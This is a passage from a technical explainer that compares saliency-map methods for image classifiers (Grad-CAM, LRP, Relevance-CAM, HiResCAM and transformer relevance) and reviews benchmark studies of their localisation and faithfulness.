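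Relevance-CAM differs from Grad-CAM even with an averaging head, because a channel's relevance already includes its activations and multiplying by the feature map counts them twice. In the 2×2 example from the last section, LRP-0 gave the two channels total relevances of 3 and −1. The top left cell then gets 3 × 4 = 12 and the top right gets 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, so the right cell is a third as bright as the left, compared with a quarter in the Grad-CAM map. Lee and colleagues' version uses the z+ rule and starts with negative relevance for the other classes, which changes the weights further.

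The test compared the method with Grad-CAM and two of its relatives, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, at four depths of ResNet-50. Grad-CAM++ averages only the positive derivatives, weighting each cell separately. Score-CAM uses each enlarged feature map as a mask on the image and weights the channel by the resulting class score. The table gives the overlap between the bright area of the map and the box around the object for 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

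| Grid | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56×56 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 28×28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 14×14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 7×7 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

At each depth, all four methods start from a grid of the same size, but this doesn't guarantee that their maps agree. Their scores are identical on the 7×7 grid but range from 0.12 to 0.30 on the 56×56 grid. Even on the 7×7 grid, the maps may still differ, because two maps can overlap a box equally well in different places. Ties are also more likely with only 49 cells and large objects. However, the paper's example pictures do look alike at this layer.

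### Patch grids in transformers

Saliency maps for vision transformers also often start from a grid, although these models have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. With patches of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 image gives 14×14 tokens, the same grid size as VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Attention layers then mix information between the tokens, and the class scores come from one extra token, the classification token.

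Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combine relevance with derivatives to trace this mixing. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head has a table of weights for how much every token takes from every other token. The method works as follows:

1. For every entry in every table, multiply its relevance by the derivative of the class score with respect to it, and set negative products to zero.
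2. Average the tables over the heads of each layer.
3. Add 1 to each token's entry for itself, to account for the shortcut connections that carry a token past the attention layer.
4. Multiply the tables of all the layers together, and read off the row for the classification token.

This row has one number per patch, and the relevance calculation doesn't make it any finer. With 16×16-pixel patches, the map therefore has 196 values and needs as much enlargement as a Grad-CAM map for VGG-16.

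LRP can produce a map finer than the token grid. Each token starts out as a weighted sum of the pixels in its patch, so LRP can divide the token's relevance among those pixels. Chefer and colleagues describe plain LRP as propagating relevance all the way to the input image. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on CAM-style methods and still lists the alignment between tokens and pixels as an unsolved difficulty.

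### Relevance at the pixels

When LRP continues to the input pixels of a convolutional network, its map needs no upsampling, and neighbouring pixels can differ by any amount. Using the flat rule in the first layer blurs the map over 3×3 pixels in VGG-16 and 7×7 in ResNet-50, far too little to produce the broad blobs of an upsampled map.

A pixel-level LRP map may resemble a Grad-CAM map because the relevance is concentrated where Grad-CAM's cells are bright, or because someone smoothed the LRP map before showing it. The resemblance can't come from enlarging the LRP map, which is already at pixel resolution.

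### A cell depends on more than its patch

Upsampling draws each cell of the coarse map over its own patch of the photograph, but the cell's receptive field is much larger. In VGG-16, the patch is 16 pixels wide and the receptive field is 196. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore call enlarging CAM maps "not theoretically justified", and warn that the maps may localise evidence more tightly than the network does. In the worst case, the highlighted area would entirely miss the pixels that caused the activation. They consider such cases rather artificial, and say that the maps do fairly well in tests of whether the highlighted areas affect the output.

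They suspect that people trust the enlarged maps partly because segmentation networks, which label every pixel, also enlarge a coarse grid. But those networks are trained on a label for each pixel, which pushes each cell in the grid to represent the area around it. An image classifier is trained only on one label for the whole picture, so nothing in its training requires a cell to represent its own patch.

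The objection is stronger for transformers. In a convolutional network, shifting an object in the photograph shifts its activations in roughly the same way, which gives some reason to link cells in the map to places in the image. Transformers don't have this property, and attention can bring information into a token from anywhere in the image. Mucsányi and colleagues find it unclear whether a token still describes its original patch after all the attention layers, and they expect CAM not to work well on transformers.

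#### Gaussian upsampling

One response is to draw each cell as large as the area of the image it depends on. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, measured this area for VGG-16 by averaging, over many images, the derivatives of the last feature map with respect to the pixels. Pixels in the middle of the area had the most influence, and the falloff closely fit a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 31.8 pixels horizontally and 33.4 vertically.

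Gaussian upsampling replaces each cell with a bell of this size, multiplied by the cell's value, and adds up all the bells:

$$L_{xy} = \sum_{i,j} L_{ij} \exp\left[-\frac{(x-16i)^2}{2\sigma_X^2} - \frac{(y-16j)^2}{2\sigma_Y^2}\right]$$

A bell is about 75 pixels wide at half its height, compared with 16 for the hill that bilinear interpolation makes from one VGG-16 cell. The method makes the map blurrier instead of recovering detail, on the grounds that a cell's value can't be used to locate its evidence more precisely.

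Kim and colleagues also drop Grad-CAM's averaging and give each cell its own derivative, as HiResCAM does. They call the combination Extended-CAM. To test it, they masked all but the brightest half of the pixels in each image and measured the average drop in the network's confidence in the class. The percentages below are for VGG-16 on Pascal VOC, and lower is better.

| Weights | Bilinear | Gaussian |
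|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.9% | 43.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| Extended-CAM | 79.2% | 39.9% |

In the last row, changing only how the same cells are enlarged moves the score from by far the worst to the best. A likely reason is the max pooling after VGG-16's last convolutional layer, which leaves at least three quarters of each channel's derivatives at zero. Without averaging, the bright cells are scattered, and wide bells fill the gaps between them.

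Kim and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's averaging as a hidden form of smoothing. When they used separate derivatives but narrowed the bells to a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the maps looked quite similar to Grad-CAM's. Two methods that weight the cells differently can therefore produce similar maps because one averages its weights and the other blurs its results.

The test may favour smooth maps for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Keeping the highest-scoring half of a smooth map leaves a few large pieces of the photograph, while a scattered map leaves many fragments. A network could lose confidence in the fragments just because they look nothing like its training images. Gaussian upsampling also uses the same bell-shaped weighting for every cell and image, so it can't correct for evidence that was to one side of a cell's centre.

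#### Continuing to the pixels with LRP

*Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* describes FG-CAM (fine-grained CAM), which uses LRP instead of enlarging a coarse map. The method first multiplies each feature map in the last layer by its Grad-CAM weight, without adding up the channels. It then passes these values down through the network with the z+ rule, and with the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the pixels. Finally, it adds up the channels and sets negative sums to zero.

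With an averaging head, the products in FG-CAM's first step are the relevances that LRP-0 assigns to the last convolutional layer. FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights is then composite LRP with a ReLU at the end. With VGG-16's flattening head, the two methods start from different values at that layer.

The paper's tests used VGG-16 with batch normalisation and again kept the top half of the pixels, this time blurring the rest. At the 56×56 grid, confidence fell by 83.8% with Grad-CAM and 19.7% with FG-CAM. At pixel resolution, it fell by 25.5% with LRP and 16.8% with FG-CAM. The share of the pixel-level map inside the object's box was similar for LRP (48.4%) and FG-CAM (49.5%).

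The LRP baseline, unlike the common composites, used the z+ rule in every layer above the pixels, so its maps depended only weakly on the class. The comparison suggests that starting from class-specific values at the last convolutional layer helps, but it doesn't show that FG-CAM is better than the common composites.

#### Enlarging the photograph first

CAMERAS, a method by Jalwana and colleagues, runs the network on copies of the photograph enlarged to widths of up to about 1,000 pixels. At the largest size, ResNet-50's last grid has about 32×32 cells instead of 7×7. The method enlarges the activations and derivatives from each copy to the size of the original image, averages both over the copies, and multiplies the two averages at each pixel. It leaves out any copy that the network classifies differently.

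In the pointing game, which checks whether a map's brightest point lies on the object, this raised ResNet-50's score from 90.4% with Grad-CAM to 94.2% on Pascal VOC, and from 57.3% to 69.9% on COCO, which has more crowded scenes. For VGG-16 on Pascal VOC, it made no real difference (86.2% against 86.6%). The pointing game uses only one point per map, so it is a weak test of fine detail.

Another drawback of the larger grid is that part of the map reflects how the network responds to a very different picture, because an object in the largest copy is more than four times as wide as in the original. Eshghi and colleagues warn that high-resolution methods in general can amplify noise if they don't target the class well.

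### Scaling, colours and overlays

The final picture also depends on how the software scales the values for display. Dividing by the maximum makes every map peak at 1, so cells of 2 and 0 look the same as cells of 0.02 and 0. A map for a class with a very low score can therefore look as vivid as the map for the highest-scoring class.

One way to display a map with negative values is to set them to zero and divide by the maximum. Another is to rescale the whole range so that the minimum becomes 0 and the maximum becomes 1. Cells of 4, 0 and −1 become 1, 0 and 0 with the first method, and 1, 0.2 and 0 with the second, so the second method gives some colour to a cell that contributed nothing.

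The enlarged map also depends on whether the software sets negative values to zero before or after the enlargement. If adjacent cells hold 2 and −2, setting the −2 to zero first, as Grad-CAM does, gives the familiar slope from 2 to 0, which extends two pixels into the negative cell. Enlarging first and then setting negative values to zero gives eight pixels of 2, 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the whole negative cell stays dark.

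Extreme values are mostly a problem in pixel-level maps. If one pixel has a relevance of 100 and the object's other pixels have 5, dividing by the maximum leaves those pixels at 5% brightness. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that outliers can make everything else in a map look about equally important. A common remedy is clipping, which sets all values above some limit to that limit. Clipping at the 99th percentile gives the brightest 500 or so pixels of a 224×224 map the same value and makes the rest easier to see. The map then looks fuller, and probably more like a Grad-CAM map, although the underlying relevance scores haven't changed.

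Colours can mislead when maps from two methods appear side by side. Bach and colleagues use yellow to dark red for evidence for the class, green for neutral areas and blue for evidence against it. Grad-CAM pictures often use a rainbow scale in which blue is the lowest value, which is zero after the ReLU. Blue therefore marks evidence against the class in one picture and the absence of positive evidence in the other.

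Most published maps are also semi-transparent layers on top of the photograph, so the outline of the dog is visible in every picture, even if the map itself is a shapeless blob. Bach and colleagues also use the coarse map to control transparency, so the photograph is visible only where relevance is high. Both kinds of overlay help people see which part of the scene a blob covers, but they add the photograph's edges to maps that don't contain them. Correlating two such overlays would partly compare the photograph with itself.

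## Experiments that compare the methods at the same layer

Published comparisons often put a gradient or LRP map computed at the pixels next to a Grad-CAM map computed at the last convolutional layer, so the maps differ both in method and in how much of the network they explain. In VGG19, the pixel-level methods trace the score back through 16 convolutional and three fully connected layers, while Grad-CAM traces it through only the three fully connected layers. If the Grad-CAM map looks better, this may be because tracing the score through fewer layers is easier.

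Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed this confound by running every method at the same layers. They split the network at a chosen layer and applied each method only to the part after the split, treating the activations there as the input. This first study used VGG11 and ResNet-18 and left out LRP. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), adds LRP and five more networks: VGG19, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet.

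### The grid pointing game

The test images are 2×2 grids of ImageNet photographs from four different classes. Each photograph is one that the network classifies correctly on its own with at least 99% confidence. For each of the four classes, a method makes a map of the whole grid, and the localisation score is the fraction of the map's positive values that fall inside the right photograph:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

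Here $x_i$ is the photograph of class $i$, and $A^+(p)$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, or zero if that value is negative. If the positive values add up to 6 in $x_i$ and to 1, 1 and 0 in the other three photographs, the score is 0.75. A uniform map scores 0.25.

Rao and colleagues built 500 grids, which gave 2,000 maps per method at each layer. They tested the methods in detail at the pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. Maps from the two deeper layers were coarse, so the researchers used bilinear interpolation to enlarge them to the grid's 448×448 pixels.

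The score depends only on which photograph the positive values fall in. A map that highlights a dog's head and a map that highlights the grass next to the dog would both score 1, so different maps can get the same score. The score is also reliable only if the other three photographs contain no evidence for the class. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners, where covering parts of the second dog changes the network's score for the first dog's class. A faithful map of that grid should highlight both dogs, which would lower the map's score. A second test in the same study avoids this problem by cutting the connections between the photographs.

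The image grids also change how VGG networks compute class scores. A 448×448 image gives a 14×14 grid of cells after the last pooling step, but the fully connected layers expect 7×7. Rao and colleagues therefore slide the classification head over the larger grid and average the class scores from its 64 positions. A cell near the middle passes through the head at 49 of these positions, with different weights each time, so its derivative is an average over many weights. This makes VGG19 behave a little more like a network with an averaging head, and probably brings gradient × input closer to Grad-CAM than for a single photograph.

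### Results by depth

| Method | At the pixels | At the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | near chance | exactly chance with an averaging head, slightly better on VGG19 |
| Gradient × input | near chance | about as good as Grad-CAM |
| Integrated gradients | near chance | about as good as Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM | below chance on VGG19 | good |
| LRP, mostly with the z+ rule | good | good |

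Grad-CAM fails when applied to the input pixels because the only channels there are red, green and blue. Multiplying each colour by one number and adding the results gives a recoloured copy of the whole grid. Grad-CAM's scores stay poor until close to the last convolutional layer, whereas those of gradient × input and integrated gradients rise steadily with depth. Rao and colleagues found the same trends in all seven networks.

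The agreement between gradient × input and Grad-CAM at the last layer is expected for five of the seven networks. These networks have averaging heads, so the two maps must match before Grad-CAM's ReLU, and the localisation score ignores the negative values that the ReLU removes. Integrated gradients with a zero reference also gives the same map, because the derivatives of a linear head don't change along the path. A real difference could have appeared only in VGG11 and VGG19, where the methods still mostly agreed.

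The gradient saliency map at the last layer is flat for the same five networks, as in the earlier 2×2 example, and scores 0.25. On VGG19, the max pooling after the last convolutional layer gives the map a checkerboard pattern that is only slightly brighter in the right photograph.

Most other CAM-style methods, such as Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, improved at the last layer of VGG19 but still localised poorly for about half the grids, even though their maps had the same resolution as Grad-CAM's.

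### How LRP keeps its score down to the pixels

The LRP maps in the main comparison used LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the pixels. They localised well at every depth, even at the pixels, where the maps explained the whole network and needed no enlargement. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the z+ rule, under which a neuron passes on only relevance of the same sign as its own. The signs at the pixels then depend largely on the signs at the last convolutional layer.

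For a network without shortcut connections, such as VGG19, this can be written as

$$R_p = \sum_{k,i,j} s^k_{ij}(p)\, R^k_{ij}$$

where $R^k_{ij}$ is the relevance of one cell of channel $k$ in the last convolutional layer, and $s^k_{ij}(p)$ is the fraction of it that reaches pixel $p$. These fractions are never negative, and apart from biases they add up to 1 over all the pixels.

Bilinear interpolation also computes each pixel as a weighted sum of cells in which no weight is negative. But its weights depend only on distance, while the fractions $s^k_{ij}(p)$ depend on the photograph and the trained filters, so LRP can give neighbouring pixels very different amounts of relevance. Because LRP redistributes relevance from the layer where Grad-CAM is computed, its pixel-level map can highlight the same regions as a Grad-CAM map without any upsampling.

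LRP-0 behaves differently. In a simplified example, a grid has only two photographs, with a relevance of 4 in the right one and −4 in the wrong one at the last convolutional layer. Every neuron from that layer down has two inputs whose contributions are in the ratio 6 to −2, and no two neurons share an input. The z+ rule passes on 4 and −4 at every layer, so the localisation score stays at 1. With LRP-0, the 4 becomes 6 and −2 one layer down, and the −4 becomes −6 and 2. The positive relevance is now 6 in the right photograph and 2 in the wrong one, so the score falls to 0.75.

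After four layers, the positive relevance is 34 in the right photograph and 30 in the wrong one. The score has fallen to 0.53, just above the 0.5 expected by chance with two photographs. The total relevance of each photograph is still 4 or −4, but it is now the sum of large positive and negative values that nearly cancel.

Rao and colleagues tested their explanation by varying γ in LRP-γ. They kept LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the pixels, and set γ in the other convolutional layers to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 0.25. They compared these settings with the z+ rule, which LRP-γ approaches as γ grows. On both VGG19 and ResNet-152, maps made with γ up to 0.01 localised poorly, especially at the pixels, while maps made with larger values did well at all three depths.

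This is good evidence that suppressing negative contributions causes the high scores. It also makes the scores weaker evidence about the whole network. Rao and colleagues point out that the successful maps leave out the negative contributions in the intermediate layers, which are part of the network's computation, and depend largely on how well the last layer localises.

### Smoothing a pixel-level map

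In the two-photograph example, LRP-0 lost its localisation because positive and negative values were mixed, but the total for each photograph was still right. Averaging neighbouring pixels should therefore restore the localisation. Rao and colleagues tested this by smoothing pixel-level maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input with Gaussian kernels up to 257 pixels wide, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the width. On VGG19, integrated gradients smoothed with the widest kernel localised better than Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

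They also calculated the rank correlation between the localisation scores of the smoothed maps and those of Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer:

| Pixel-level method | Network | No smoothing | Width 17 | Width 65 | Width 129 | Width 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
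| Gradient × input | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | ResNet-152 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The 0.78 for VGG19 compares the maps' localisation scores, one per map, rather than their pixels. It means that Grad-CAM and smoothed integrated gradients tend to localise well on the same grids. Some of this agreement could arise because certain grids, such as the one with two dogs, are hard for every method. The study's example maps do look similar, though, including for grids where Grad-CAM localises badly. The smoothed maps are somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's.

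Rao and colleagues suggest that smoothing works because a cell late in the network effectively depends on a limited area of the image. Summing gradient × input over that area would approximate the area's contribution to the score, apart from biases. The 129-pixel-wide kernel has a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, about the same as Kim and colleagues measured for the last feature map of VGG-16. This fits the explanation only loosely, because the best kernel for gradient × input was half as wide.

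Smoothing hardly helped gradient × input on ResNet-152. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which VGG19 lacks. Batch normalisation centres the values entering the next layer around zero, so the sign of a contribution no longer indicates whether it supports the class, and much of that information moves into the biases. They repeated the test on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, and larger smoothing kernels again brought no systematic improvement.

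Biases may also explain why integrated gradients did better on ResNet-152. The values from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the reference image's, even in a network with biases. Gradient × input omits the biases' contribution to the score, and smoothing can't restore it.

These results for gradient × input also apply to LRP-0 in ReLU networks. Blurring an LRP-0 map before displaying it can therefore make it more like a Grad-CAM map on VGG19, but has much less effect on a ResNet.

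SmoothGrad was less effective than this kind of blurring in most of the comparisons. It also needed many more passes through the network, because Rao and colleagues used 15 noisy copies.

The supplement compares the localisation scores of every pair of methods on VGG19. At the input pixels, the CAM-style methods correlate poorly with each other and with the other methods, while the gradient-based and occlusion-based methods correlate moderately to strongly among themselves. At the last convolutional layer, all methods correlate moderately to strongly with each other. The authors think this may be because explaining only the classification head is much easier, since every method uses the same activations unchanged.

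### Combining maps from several layers

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, had already compared methods layer by layer, using the pointing game on photographs from Pascal VOC. They also combined each method's maps from different layers, hoping to join the fine detail of early layers with the class-specific information of late ones. They tried four ways of weighting the layers and either added or multiplied the maps. One way weighted each layer by the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on its activations.

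The table gives the percentage of hits on difficult photographs, where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Always pointing at the centre would score 42.4%.

| Method | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, best combination | VGG-16, best layer | VGG-16, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 70.3 | 69.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.3 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 67.8 |
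| Gradient × input | 81.9 | 83.8 | 74.5 | 77.4 |

At their best layers, Grad-CAM and gradient × input are within half a percentage point of each other on both networks. This result on ordinary photographs agrees with the experiments on artificial grids. Gradient saliency is clearly worse on the difficult photographs, but over all photographs it and Grad-CAM both scored 86.6% on VGG-16. The pointing game evidently doesn't separate the methods well when objects are large and near the centre.

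Combining layers improved gradient × input on both networks but made Grad-CAM considerably worse on VGG-16. These results are for the best of several combinations, so small gains may be partly due to selection. Grad-CAM got worse because its maps from earlier layers are poor. At most layers of ResNet-50, the brightest point of its map fell on the object less often than the centre of the image did.

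Rebuffi and colleagues also blame Grad-CAM's single weight per channel, which can't correct for channels in early layers that respond to many classes. Their linear classifiers were generally more accurate at deeper layers, which supports this explanation.

They also compared VGG-16's maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The correlation was negative for both Grad-CAM and gradient × input, so regions that counted for one class tended to count against the other. For guided backpropagation, it was close to 1 at every layer, so the maps barely depended on the class. The pointing game wouldn't necessarily detect this, because a map that doesn't depend on the class can still be brightest on the main object.

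### Certified maps

Small changes to an image can greatly alter a saliency map without changing the predicted class. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) developed a way to guarantee that parts of a map stay the same under such changes, and tested 12 methods at the pixels and at the last layer. They used four convolutional networks and a vision transformer, but ran LRP only on the convolutional networks.

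Their procedure makes 100 noisy copies of the image and computes a map for each. In every map, it marks the top *K* percent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. If a pixel gets the same label with a probability above 75%, the procedure certifies that label, and otherwise it abstains. The 75% threshold and the amount of noise determine how large a change to the image the certificate covers:

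$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the threshold and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The certificate holds, with 99.9% confidence, for any change whose squared values sum to less than $R^2$. A change of size $R$, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224×224 image, is about 0.0003 per number. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

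At the input layer, LRP had the second-highest share of certified pixels, after RISE, a method that averages the network's responses to many random masks. Gradient × input and integrated gradients had almost none. All methods were more stable at the last layer.

Anani and colleagues also ran the grid pointing game on the certified pixels alone. At the last layer, Grad-CAM was among the best of the CAM-style methods, while gradient saliency was near chance despite having a very high share of certified pixels. On ResNet-18, gradient saliency's maps at that layer are nearly constant, which makes them both stable and uninformative. At the input layer, gradient saliency had few certified pixels. They were mostly in the right photograph, but there were too few of them to explain much.

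Anani and colleagues then deleted the certified pixels, most important first, and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. For maps computed at the input layer, the drop was steepest with LRP and RISE and smallest with Grad-CAM. At the last layer, the drop was also steep with gradient saliency, even though it localised no better than chance. They suspect that deleting its grid-like pattern disrupts the image without removing the relevant evidence. If so, a map can score well on a deletion test without identifying that evidence.

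### Gradient and LRP scores in a 2026 benchmark

Zimmermann and colleagues tested gradients, several forms of LRP and their own game-based variant of the αβ rule on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 16×16-pixel patches. They used 565 test images with object outlines, which are stricter than bounding boxes because they exclude the background next to the object. Each method ran in its usual form, so the CAM-style methods were compared with the others at different layers, but gradients and LRP were both traced back to the input.

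The table gives the share of the map inside the outline (higher is better) and a pixel-flipping score (lower is better). Pixel flipping removes pixels in order of their map values and measures how much of the network's output remains over the first 20% of removals. AttnLRP is a version of LRP with special rules for attention layers.

| Method | Share inside the outline | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
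| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 2 | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Game-based variant | 0.711 | 7.48 |

LRP-γ and AttnLRP beat the plain gradient on both measures. The game-based variant has the best localisation, but at pixel flipping it beats only the gradient. It localises well because it concentrates relevance on the strongest connections, which can remove evidence that the network used but that lies outside the object. Zimmermann and colleagues state that "mask agreement is not faithfulness". They chose this version of the variant for its localisation on a separate set of images. The version they chose for faithfulness scored 6.78 at pixel flipping, still behind LRP-γ and AttnLRP.

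On the convolutional networks, the best LRP results were 0.613 for VGG-16 (with LRP-ε) and 0.711 for ResNet-50 (with LRP-γ). The game-based variant reached 0.685 and 0.719, respectively. CAM-style and perturbation methods led on the pointing game and on a measure that counts only the highest-scoring pixels, so the ranking depends on the localisation measure.

Coarse maps can have an unfair advantage in the pointing game. KernelSHAP scored highest on ViT-B/16, with 96.1%, but it divided each image into about 80 patches and gave every pixel in a patch the same value. All the pixels in the brightest patch therefore tied for first place, and the map scored a hit if any one of them was on the object. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead scored one pixel drawn at random from that patch, KernelSHAP no longer had the highest score.

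## Tests with known answers and with randomised weights

When two saliency maps look alike, a localisation score on ordinary photographs can't show which is faithful, because nobody knows for certain which parts of a photograph the network used. Some researchers have therefore built test cases where they know at least part of the answer in advance. Others replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and check whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on what the network learned. These tests give nearly opposite results for Grad-CAM and for LRP with the z+ rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only.

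### Sub-images that cannot affect the score

In the standard grid pointing game, the network processes all four photographs together, so a second dog can raise the score for the first dog's breed. Rao and colleagues designed a stricter version called DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. The head for the top left photograph has no connections to the other three, so they cannot affect its class scores. Blanking out the other photographs would give a weaker guarantee, because a network can respond to the shape and position of a blank patch.

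The top left and bottom right photographs show the same class. A method that highlights everything typical of the class would mark both, although only one can affect the score. The researchers made 1,000 of these grids and mapped the score for each of these two corners, which gave 2,000 maps per method at each layer.

Gradient × input performs almost perfectly. The derivative of the score with respect to any value in a disconnected photograph is zero, so the product is zero too. Gradient saliency and LRP also score close to 1. They do slightly worse at deeper layers because enlarging the coarse maps spreads some of the values across the borders between photographs.

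Grad-CAM highlights both photographs of the class. Suppose each photograph covers only one cell, and a channel that responds to dogs has an activation of 3 in the top left and bottom right cells and 0 in the others. If the derivative is 0.8 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, the channel weight is the average of the four derivatives, 0.2. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by this weight and gives both dogs a value of 0.6, so its localisation score is 0.5. Gradient × input gives 2.4 to the first dog and 0 to the second. LayerCAM also weights each cell separately, so it avoids this problem.

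An ordinary ResNet-50 can't produce this error at its last convolutional layer, because its averaging head gives a dog the same weight wherever it appears. Rao and colleagues think the error could matter in practice when a model learns to rely on one fixed region of the image.

DiFull checks only whether a map stays inside the right photograph. At the last convolutional layer of a network with an averaging head, the gradient saliency map is flat inside that photograph and zero outside it, so it gets a nearly perfect score without locating anything. The scattered pixel-level maps from gradient × input also score well, although they score near chance on ordinary grids. A good score is therefore only weak evidence for a method, although a bad score is strong evidence against it.

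### The same network written differently

LRP with the z+ rule passes DiFull on the standard networks, but Rao and colleagues made it fail without changing any class score. They inserted a linear layer between the last feature maps and the first fully connected layer. Most of the new neurons pass on the connected photograph's features unchanged. Two extra neurons add up all the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The next layer adds these two values, so they cancel.

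Suppose the connected photograph contributes 4 to a neuron in the next layer, all of it positive, and the two extra neurons contribute 96 and −96. The neuron's value is still 4. If its relevance is also 4, the z+ rule ignores the −96 and divides the relevance in the ratio 4 to 96. The connected photograph then gets 0.16 and the disconnected ones get 3.84, although they have no influence on the score.

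LRP-0 would give the two extra neurons relevances of 96 and −96. Both amounts go back to the same cells in the same proportions and cancel there, so the map doesn't change. This is expected because LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient × input, and rewriting a network without changing its function doesn't change its derivatives.

When the researchers made the change to VGG19, almost all the relevance moved to the disconnected photographs. The example is artificial, and such a layer is unlikely to arise by accident in training. But LRP also depends on ordinary implementation choices, such as whether the software merges batch normalisation into the convolutions. It may therefore pass DiFull on one form of a network and fail on an equivalent form.

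### How far Grad-CAM departs from the score

Draelos and Carin used networks in which they could calculate exactly how much each cell of the last convolutional layer added to the score. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in a single fully connected layer without average pooling, and trained them further on Pascal VOC. In these networks, the HiResCAM map consists of exactly these contributions.

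They measured the distance between each map and the true contributions. For the ResNet, the average distance for Grad-CAM ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. For HiResCAM it was necessarily zero for every class, because the HiResCAM map was itself the reference. The experiment adds to the proof by showing that Grad-CAM's averaging moves its maps away from the true contributions with trained weights as well as in constructed examples.

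Grad-CAM's less faithful maps still matched the objects slightly better. The researchers chose the best brightness threshold for each class and method, then measured how much the maps overlapped with the object's outline. The overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet.

People also tended to prefer the Grad-CAM maps. For 250 pairs of an image and a class, Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet side by side and collected 3,750 answers about their size, shape and focus. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers rated Grad-CAM as more focused and 13% chose HiResCAM. In one image that they analysed channel by channel, averaging had given more weight to channels that happened to cover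 more of the object.

They also give two examples from chest CT scans in which the abnormality was in the lungs. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall. These examples show that the error can occur where it matters, but not how often it occurs.

### Questions about synthetic scenes

CLEVR-XAI tests whether a map highlights the object needed to answer a question. Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 simple objects of varying shape, colour, size and material on a plain grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The scene contains only one tiny cyan sphere, and the program that generated the image also recorded which pixels belong to it.

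The relevant object in an image can change with the question, so always highlighting the most prominent object doesn't work. The test has 39,761 simple questions with a single target object and 100,000 complex ones that can involve several.

The test model is a Relation Network with four convolutional layers. It pairs the cells of their output and combines each pair with a numerical representation of the question. Several fully connected layers then turn these combinations into scores for 28 possible answers. The trained model answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and Arras and colleagues evaluated maps only for correct answers.

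They used two measures. Mass accuracy is the fraction of the map's total value that lies on the target. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the map's N brightest pixels that lie on the target, where N is the number of pixels in the target. If the target covers 200 pixels and 150 of the 200 brightest pixels are on it, the rank accuracy is 0.75. The table gives average results for the simple questions. A "large target" has more than 1,000 pixels.

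| Method | Mass on target | Rank accuracy | Mass on large target | Rank accuracy, large target | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
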